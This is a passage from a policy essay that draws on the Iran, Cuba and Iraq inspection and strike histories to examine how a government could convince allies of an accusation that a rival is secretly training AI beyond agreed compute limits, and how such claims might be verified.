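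Iran's uranium stock helps explain why allies reacted so much more mildly than in 1981. On 16 June the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing the dirty work for everyone. President Emmanuel Macron of France was more careful, saying that destroying Iran's nuclear facilities might be considered legitimate but that the American strikes had no legal basis. The Security Council met several times during the attack but passed no resolution. European governments stayed out of the bombing. Three months later, Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in the 2015 deal to restore UN sanctions.

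The attack also stopped an inspection that Iran had already accepted. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to see it the next day but cancelled when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium.

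Before the attack, inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) sets out what happened to their access afterwards:

1. By the end of June 2025 the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.
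2. In late August inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the attackers had not hit.
3. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site, including the bombed ones.
4. In October and November inspectors made ten visits to seven undamaged facilities.
5. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. Iran declared the Cairo agreement dead the same day.
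6. By 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The other was an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material.

Iran never let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors into any of the bombed sites or told them what had become of the uranium there. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so by February 2026 its check on that uranium was more than seven months overdue. Inspectors had to rely on commercial satellite images. These showed vehicles moving around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 60%, but not whether anyone was removing it.

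The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be working. Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair its bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But he couldn't say where the uranium was, though the IAEA believes more than 200 kg is at a single site. Nearly bomb-grade uranium that is unaccounted for is in some ways more worrying than a known stock under inspection.

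### The war from February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification, and planned technical talks for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government gave several reasons for the war, including stopping Iran from getting a nuclear bomb and changing the regime.

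President Trump had said that month that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, though he had earlier described the programme as "obliterated". The IAEA could neither confirm nor refute this. Its report of 27 February noted activity at the bombed enrichment plants, but the agency said it couldn't tell the purpose without going in. The first attack had led to the loss of that access, which was the best way to check the case for the second attack.

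Allies split over the attack. Canada, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Argentina supported it, while France, Italy, Brazil and Turkey opposed it. Britain refused to let the United States use its bases for the first strikes, then on 1 March allowed their use for what it called defensive strikes on Iranian capabilities. Spain refused to let the United States use its bases at Rota and Morón, and Trump threatened Spain with trade sanctions. Neither refusal stopped the attack. In polls across 30 countries, an average of 81% of people opposed the war.

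The Security Council's Resolution 2817 condemned Iran's retaliatory strikes on Gulf states, where Iranian drones had also hit the Amazon data centres described earlier. The Council passed no resolution against the American and Israeli attack, and the United States could have vetoed one.

The second round of bombing seems to have achieved much less against the nuclear programme, since most of what bombs could easily reach was already in ruins. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) lists damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. Shafaq News reported that after three months of war, the agency had made no major change to its overall assessment of the programme.

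The attack disrupted inspections more. The agency stopped all its work in Iran when the attack began, and its inspectors returned only to Bushehr, for three days in June. In September the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) complained that no inspections had taken place in the latest reporting period. In November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had again visited only Bushehr in the last quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

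Allies that would not support the war have continued to accuse Iran of breaching its nuclear obligations. On 9 September 2026 Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed that the IAEA report Iran to the Security Council, and the agency's Board agreed by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. In June 2025 the Board had found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3. The Board's membership changes every year, so the two votes aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the bombing reduced support for the accusation.

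The IAEA board's vote to refer Iran to the UN Security Council had little practical effect, because Russia and China opposed it and can veto any penalty. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said American and Israeli aggression caused the loss of access that the two countries now complain about. Grossi answers that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran can't suspend it under any circumstances. He is on firm legal ground, but a government at war would understandably hesitate to show foreigners where its surviving uranium is.

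Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the IAEA's findings as a pretext for bombing, since both attacks followed reports by the agency. In November 2026 the State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward could turn inspectors into spies. Grossi promised to protect confidential information. States considering a compute agreement will have noticed this dispute, because a register of every large data centre's location would also help an attacker choose targets.

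By late November 2026, the war had not been settled. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could see the damaged sites only after the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions. Trump had suggested he didn't need a deal with Iran.

### Did allied support change the outcome?

The raids with more allied support were not more successful. Allies supported the 2018 strikes most openly, but Syria kept some of its chemical weapons. Israel acted alone at al-Kibar, without any public endorsement, and Syria is not known to have built another reactor.

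The differences between the targets explain more. Al-Kibar and Osirak were single buildings that Syria and Iraq could not easily replace without foreign help. Iran had its own experts and several plants, and it could move its uranium. A compute project would probably be more like Iran's programme. Its owner could move the most valuable chips by lorry before a raid and keep copies of a trained model anywhere.

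Allies may still affect the outcome through what they sell afterwards. France agreed in principle to help rebuild Osirak, but the talks failed and Iraq never got another reactor like it. A raided laboratory would need to replace its chips, so a promise from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands not to help it do so could matter more than their praise for the raid.

Allied support seems to have had more influence on reactions. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on Osirak in 1981, but in 2018 it rejected a Russian draft condemning three of its permanent members for their strikes on Syria. Those three could have vetoed the draft, however, and their strikes, unlike Israel's, followed the deaths of civilians. Israel's strike on Al-Kibar drew less protest than either, largely because neither Israel nor Syria wanted to talk about it.

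Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. Suppose three of the six raids had strong allied support, and only those three succeeded. Chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 20, and the real pattern is much less clear. Allies also tend to support raids when the evidence is good or success looks likely, so even a clear pattern wouldn't show that their support caused the success.

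The choice of cases is also a problem. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941. The six cases here leave out attacks such as Iran's 1980 raid on Osirak and Iraq's repeated bombing of Bushehr later that decade.

For a larger study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. They found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had already fought the country with the programme, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Another team later reran the study's data and code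 and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the theory behind it.

If Fuhrmann and Kreps are right, a sufficiently frightened government will attack without its allies, as Israel did in 1981 and the United States did without Spain in 2026. An ally's refusal could still matter to a less certain government. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said he had strongly opposed an attack, fearing a war that would devastate Seoul. Clinton negotiated instead, and North Korea tested a bomb 12 years later. It is unclear how much Kim's objection influenced Clinton. But if allies' main effect is to prevent raids, comparing only the raids that took place will not reveal it.

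## How can an accusing government convince its allies?

If allies can talk a government out of a raid it thinks is necessary, the government has to persuade them that its accusation is true. The United States had to persuade its allies of an accusation about Cuba in October 1962, which was true, and of one about Iraq in February 2003, which was false.

### Cuba, October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane crossed western Cuba in six minutes and took 928 photographs. By the next afternoon, analysts studying them were almost certain they had found Soviet missiles. President Kennedy and his advisers spent most of the following week deciding in secret what to do. They chose a naval blockade, which they called a quarantine, to stop more weapons from arriving.

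Hours before Kennedy announced this on 22 October, his envoys visited the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada, each with a CIA officer to explain the photographs. Sherman Kent, the officer who briefed Charles de Gaulle, describes the visits in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972). Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at the photographs for a few seconds and said that if the president was convinced, that was enough for him. De Gaulle said he needed no evidence, because Kennedy would not have sent someone as eminent as Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, to mislead him.

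De Gaulle described Kennedy's message as "a notification and not a consultation", according to the French record (Wilson Center, *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris*, 1962). But he didn't object, because he thought a threatened country could defend itself, even with preventive measures.

People who had less reason to trust Kennedy wanted proof. Hugh Gaitskell, the British opposition leader, suspected that the Americans were passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons until he saw the photographs. British newspapers were sceptical on the morning of 23 October, so the American embassy gave them pictures that evening. In Paris, André Fontaine of Le Monde had written that American intelligence sometimes made mistakes, but he told Kent that Fidel Castro's recent complaint about American flights had convinced him that the Americans had photographed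 Cuba. The complaint didn't prove that there were missiles, but it was credible evidence of the flights because Castro had no wish to help Washington.

Kent thinks hardly anyone who saw the pictures could judge them. To an amateur, the missile sites looked like cleared fields with some long tanks and lorries in them. Even presidents and prime ministers had to rely on the photo-interpreters, so in practice they were deciding whether to trust the government that sent the pictures.

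Before this, Latin American governments had been much less willing to act against Cuba, and *The United States as Caudillo* describes their responses to American appeals as "lukewarm to frigid". The Organization of American States (OAS) met in Washington at nine in the morning on 23 October. Many ambassadors were still waiting for instructions from home, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, but they voted by late afternoon. Nineteen countries voted in favour and none against, and Uruguay abstained because its instructions hadn't arrived.

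The resolution, which Mora forwarded to the UN in *Letter dated 23 October 1962 from the Secretary-General* (1962), cited "incontrovertible evidence" of the missiles. It recommended that members take whatever measures they thought necessary, including armed force, to stop further deliveries. It also asked the UN to send observers to Cuba. The overall vote did not reflect some members' reservations. The Wilson Center's *Telegram from Mexican Foreign Ministry to Mexican Embassy, Rio de Janeiro* (1962) reports that Mexico, Brazil and Bolivia abstained in a separate vote on the part about force. The quarantine began the next morning.

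On 25 October 1962 Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed the Security Council photographs of one patch of Cuban countryside at three times. It was empty in late August. By mid-October it had a few tents and vehicles, and 24 hours later it had seven missile trailers and four launchers. In *UN Security Council Address on Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (1962), he said these were the same missiles the Soviet Union had displayed in Moscow parades, and that no nuclear warheads were visible yet.

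The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, refused to look at Stevenson's photographs. Time's *United Nations* reported his objection that Stevenson had shown the Council questionable photographs just before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Zorin was right about those earlier photographs, which showed a bomber that the CIA had painted to look like a Cuban defector's, though nobody had told Stevenson. This time Stevenson offered to direct a UN team to the missile sites if Cuba would admit one.

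Three days later Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, which ended any argument about whether they existed. *'Responsibility of the Great Ones'* (Keller, 2019) argues that the OAS and the UN helped to resolve the crisis. Their contribution is hard to judge because Kennedy had also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

### Iraq, 2002–03

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and inspectors returned after almost four years away. On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and still trying to build a nuclear bomb. He played recordings of intercepted conversations and showed satellite pictures, along with drawings of lorries that he said were mobile germ-weapon laboratories. He said solid sources backed every statement.

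Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, led the UN's search for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. Nine days after Powell spoke, Blix reported on more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice (Blix 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). His teams had found none of the weapons, only a few empty chemical munitions. But Iraq couldn't account for everything it had once had, and one of its own documents suggested that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing. Blix warned the Council not to assume that the chemicals existed, but he didn't rule it out.

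Blix also questioned one of Powell's exhibits. American analysts thought that two satellite pictures showed decontamination lorries at a munitions depot, and that Iraq was clearing the site before inspectors arrived. Blix noted that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that Iraq had declared the site, so the movements might have been routine. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, later included this reading in its account of the briefing.

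By 7 March Blix's teams had carried out more than 550 inspections, according to the United Nations (2003), and the IAEA had carried out 218 at 141 sites. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The Independent reported his finding that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were "not authentic". He also found that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were unsuitable for enriching uranium, contrary to American claims.

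Blix said the remaining work would take months. Powell replied that Iraq had made its limited progress only because a large army was waiting nearby. France refused to let the Council authorise force automatically. Germany and Canada stayed out of the invasion, and Turkey's parliament declined to let American troops attack from its territory. Britain, Australia and Poland sent forces. The war began on 20 March, 13 days after Blix gave his estimate.

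The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. In 2005 a presidential commission said American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The British inquiry reported in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about the threat with unjustified certainty.

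Powell had cited four sources for the mobile laboratories, but the American commission found that nearly all the information came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence officers had interviewed him and passed on his reports. The CIA didn't question him itself until a year after the invasion.

### How much does a second opinion add?

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 2% are secret training centres. Their method flags 90% of the real ones and 5% of the innocent ones. They will flag 18 of the 20 training centres, but also 49 of the 980 innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is guilty is

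18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

An accuser could truthfully describe its method as "90% accurate" even though it would be wrong about most of the sites it flagged. The table shows how an allied analysis changes the odds for one of these sites.

| What the allied analysts do | Chance that the site is guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| Agree after studying the same data, repeating 90% of the mistakes and confirming 98% of the real sites | 29% |
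| Agree using chip records, which also flag half of the innocent sites that misled the accuser | 40% |
| Agree using an independent method of the same quality | 87% |
| Disagree using an independent method of the same quality | 4% |

An ally that reuses the accuser's data adds almost nothing to the case, because it will probably make the same mistakes. This happened before the Iraq war, when Hans Blix told the UN Security Council that many governments' intelligence agencies were convinced Iraq still had banned weapons. Some of those agencies were relying on the same defector, known as Curveball.

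The 40% in the table may be the most realistic figure for compute. The innocent sites most likely to look suspicious in satellite pictures are large commercial data centres, which would also have a lot of AI chips. Many of the same buildings would therefore look suspicious in chip records, even though those records come from a different source.

An 87% probability that the site is a secret training centre still leaves about one chance in eight that it isn't. The probability also depends on how rare such centres are. If only 0.2% of the suspicious sites were secret training centres, the probability would be just 39% even after two independent analyses agreed.

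### What could an accuser show about a data centre?

Some of the evidence would be easy to share. Allies could buy their own satellite and infrared images and compare them with any power records they could get. Governments that host chip factories could contribute sales records without exposing a spy.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that data centres are costly to conceal, so an accuser would usually find it harder to prove what a large site was for than that it existed. During the Cuban missile crisis, Adlai Stevenson could point to launchers and missile trailers, which have no civilian use, but the chips that train a forbidden model can also be used to answer customers' questions.

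Specialists disagree about how the whole industry divides its computing between training and inference. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training to inference, but also a report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. A photograph of one building's roof is unlikely to show whether the computers inside are used for training or inference.

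Evidence of a data centre's purpose would more likely come from an informant, an intercepted message or malware inside the site's network. The accused could cut off any of these sources once it knew about them. Kent's colleagues removed place names and other details from the Cuban photographs before showing them to the press, and the pictures still seemed to show missiles. If an accuser removed everything secret from its evidence about a data centre, the rest might show only a large building with a lot of cooling equipment.

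The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking if governments made a deal before better verification equipment was ready. In August 2026 it recommended that American agencies find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it, much as they track nuclear material to support the IAEA. This would help the US government reach its own conclusions, but allies would still have to take much of the result on trust.

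Declared sites could provide better evidence. A host might hand over a hash of its training log, and inspectors might later calculate a different hash from the files it produces. Anyone could then compare the two short strings without seeing the host's code. Allies would still need to know who did the calculation and whether a technical fault could explain the difference.

The accused might object to allies seeing its other records. An article in War on the Rocks points out that patterns of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The risk of a leak grows with the number of governments that receive such records. An agreement should therefore specify in advance which records an accuser may pass to its allies.

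### How could allies check the accusation?

Allied analysts could take the raw data and write down their conclusions before hearing the accuser's. The accuser could also mix in sites known to be innocent, to measure how often the analysts raised false alarms. If the analysts examined 60 innocent sites and flagged none, the allies could be 95% confident that the method's false-alarm rate was below 5%. This would be quick, because allied agencies already work together. But analysts who use the same training and sources may share the same blind spots.

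The government and its allies could practise verification together before any dispute arises. The Institute for Progress proposes a contest in which teams, possibly from national AI institutes, run small clusters under mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. Allies who had taken part would know from experience how often the verification methods failed.

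A technical secretariat would be more convincing to countries outside the alliance. The UN inspection staff in Iraq came from 60 countries, and about a dozen governments gave them information. One tip led inspectors to a private house containing documents about enriching uranium with lasers, while others led to places with no banned weapons. Blix said inspectors could report only evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly. That rule made their reports more credible, but it meant they had no opinion on much of what the Americans claimed to know.

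Their reports also left each side free to interpret missing chemicals as it liked. Washington concluded that the chemicals were hidden, while others thought the records might simply be bad. If a secretariat couldn't find 8,000 chips, governments would probably have the same argument.

An accuser could offer a challenge inspection before considering force, much as Stevenson offered to send a UN team to the missile sites. The offer is persuasive because a government that doubted its own evidence would be reluctant to have it tested. A refusal would also be evidence of guilt, though far from proof. If guilty hosts refuse 90% of the time, and innocent hosts refuse 30% of the time to protect their secrets, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt from 27% to 52%.

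The host might use the delay to finish its training run or wipe its records. The accuser could ask it to switch off the site while the two sides arranged the visit. Allies could check for themselves, with infrared satellites, that the building had cooled down. Switching off the site would stop the run, but it wouldn't protect the records.

Convincing allies would be easier if they had already agreed on what counted as a breach. Kennedy had warned publicly in September 1962 that offensive missiles in Cuba would be a very serious matter, so nobody could say in October that he had invented the rule to suit the evidence. In 2002, the members of the Security Council unanimously approved a resolution demanding "immediate, unconditional and active" cooperation from Iraq, but by March 2003 they disagreed about whether Iraq had complied.

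The Council's 150 km limit on the range of Iraqi missiles worked much better. In February 2003 experts from several countries studied Iraq's own data on its Al Samoud 2 missile and agreed unanimously that it could fly farther than that. Iraq had destroyed 34 of these missiles by 7 March. Experts who have the records can likewise calculate whether someone has exceeded a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A ban on "attempting to build superintelligence" would leave governments arguing about intentions, as they did over Iraq's cooperation.

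Agreeing on criteria takes the fewest resources of these measures and has to come first. The offer of an inspection would probably persuade sceptics the most, because the accuser would embarrass itself in public if it was wrong.

### Would the accuser keep the same rules?

Good evidence may not be enough if allies distrust the government that presents it. The false accusation against Iraq made it harder to respond to a real attack in Syria ten years later. In 2013, Prime Minister David Cameron told the British Parliament that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion, and members then voted against strikes on Syria. UN inspectors soon confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus.

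By 2026 allies also had newer reasons to doubt Washington. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, find them sceptical of American intentions on AI and report a fear that the United States could force another country into a diplomatic agreement by using a "kill switch" on AI systems it had supplied. A compute agreement that relied on remote off switches would worsen that fear unless allies had some control over the switches.

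Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that American policy treats the rest of the world mainly as a market. It estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and expects the European Union's planned large sites, together with France's, to supply perhaps 2% of global compute. With such a large lead, the United States benefits whenever a rival has to stop training, so its allies will want to know whether it would act on the same evidence against an American company.

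Disputes over chips strengthen this suspicion. Washington has threatened to impose its export rules on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers while letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 it withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment to their factories in China, and later replaced it with yearly licences. That autumn Taiwan rejected an American proposal to move half of the chip production for the US market to the United States. If Washington accused China of hiding chips, officials in Seoul and Taipei might reasonably ask whether the accusation was about safety or trade.

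The US attack on Iran has caused similar damage, because it came between rounds of talks and the United States then threatened Spain for refusing to allow the use of its bases. Threats like this may win some support, but other governments can learn very little from support that an ally couldn't safely refuse.

Scott and Pan recommend that Washington stress its reliability, make contingency plans with its allies, and share the results of its tests on advanced AI. Washington could also let allied inspectors into American data centres under the rules it wanted China to accept. The inspectors would learn how the equipment worked and see that the limit applied to Americans too. Allowing this would be difficult for an administration that opposes any global regulation of AI, but without inspections allies would have only Washington's word that it was keeping to the limit.

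### Is there time to consult?

Consulting allies takes time and risks a leak. Stevenson asked the Council whether the United States should have told the Soviet Union what it had found and then waited through a debate that would end in a Soviet veto. Soviet forces had built one missile complex in 24 hours. A rival with a site like Colossus 2 could finish a large training run within days or move its most valuable chips overnight.

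The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know the secret. If each has a 1% chance of giving it away, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. An ally might also use its knowledge to bargain for something unrelated.

Sharing evidence early doesn't always cause a leak. Several British intelligence officers happened to be in Washington in October 1962, and some had a formal briefing on the missiles in Cuba three days before Kennedy's speech. The Soviet government still didn't find out what Kennedy knew. Allies could save more time by having a small permanent team that saw the data every week. The team would already understand the evidence, and a sudden meeting would be less likely to attract attention. A week of consultation would take up about 8% of a 90-day training run, which seems acceptable if the analysts notice the run early.

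Kennedy got de Gaulle's support without consulting him, but de Gaulle trusted Kennedy, and the quarantine was a fairly mild step that Kennedy could reverse. De Gaulle also remembered how little say he had been given. In 1966 he withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated command, after arguing that American conflicts elsewhere could drag France into a war it hadn't chosen. Macmillan, who had been quick to believe the evidence, was annoyed at the lack of warning.

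Governments can also act in stages. Allies might agree within a day to hold up chip deliveries, as quickly as the OAS agreed to the quarantine of Cuba, because they could resume deliveries if the accusation proved false. They would need much better evidence to support a raid, and could look for it while deliveries were on hold. In 2003 the United States and Britain asked their allies to support an invasion of Iraq, which nobody could undo, while inspectors were still working there.

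The harm a leak would do depends on what the accuser wants. If it only wants to stop the training run, a leak could achieve that without a confrontation, because the accused might shut the project down on hearing that others suspect it. But if the accuser wants to seize the logs and show its allies what the chips were doing, a few hours' warning could give the accused enough time to erase the logs.
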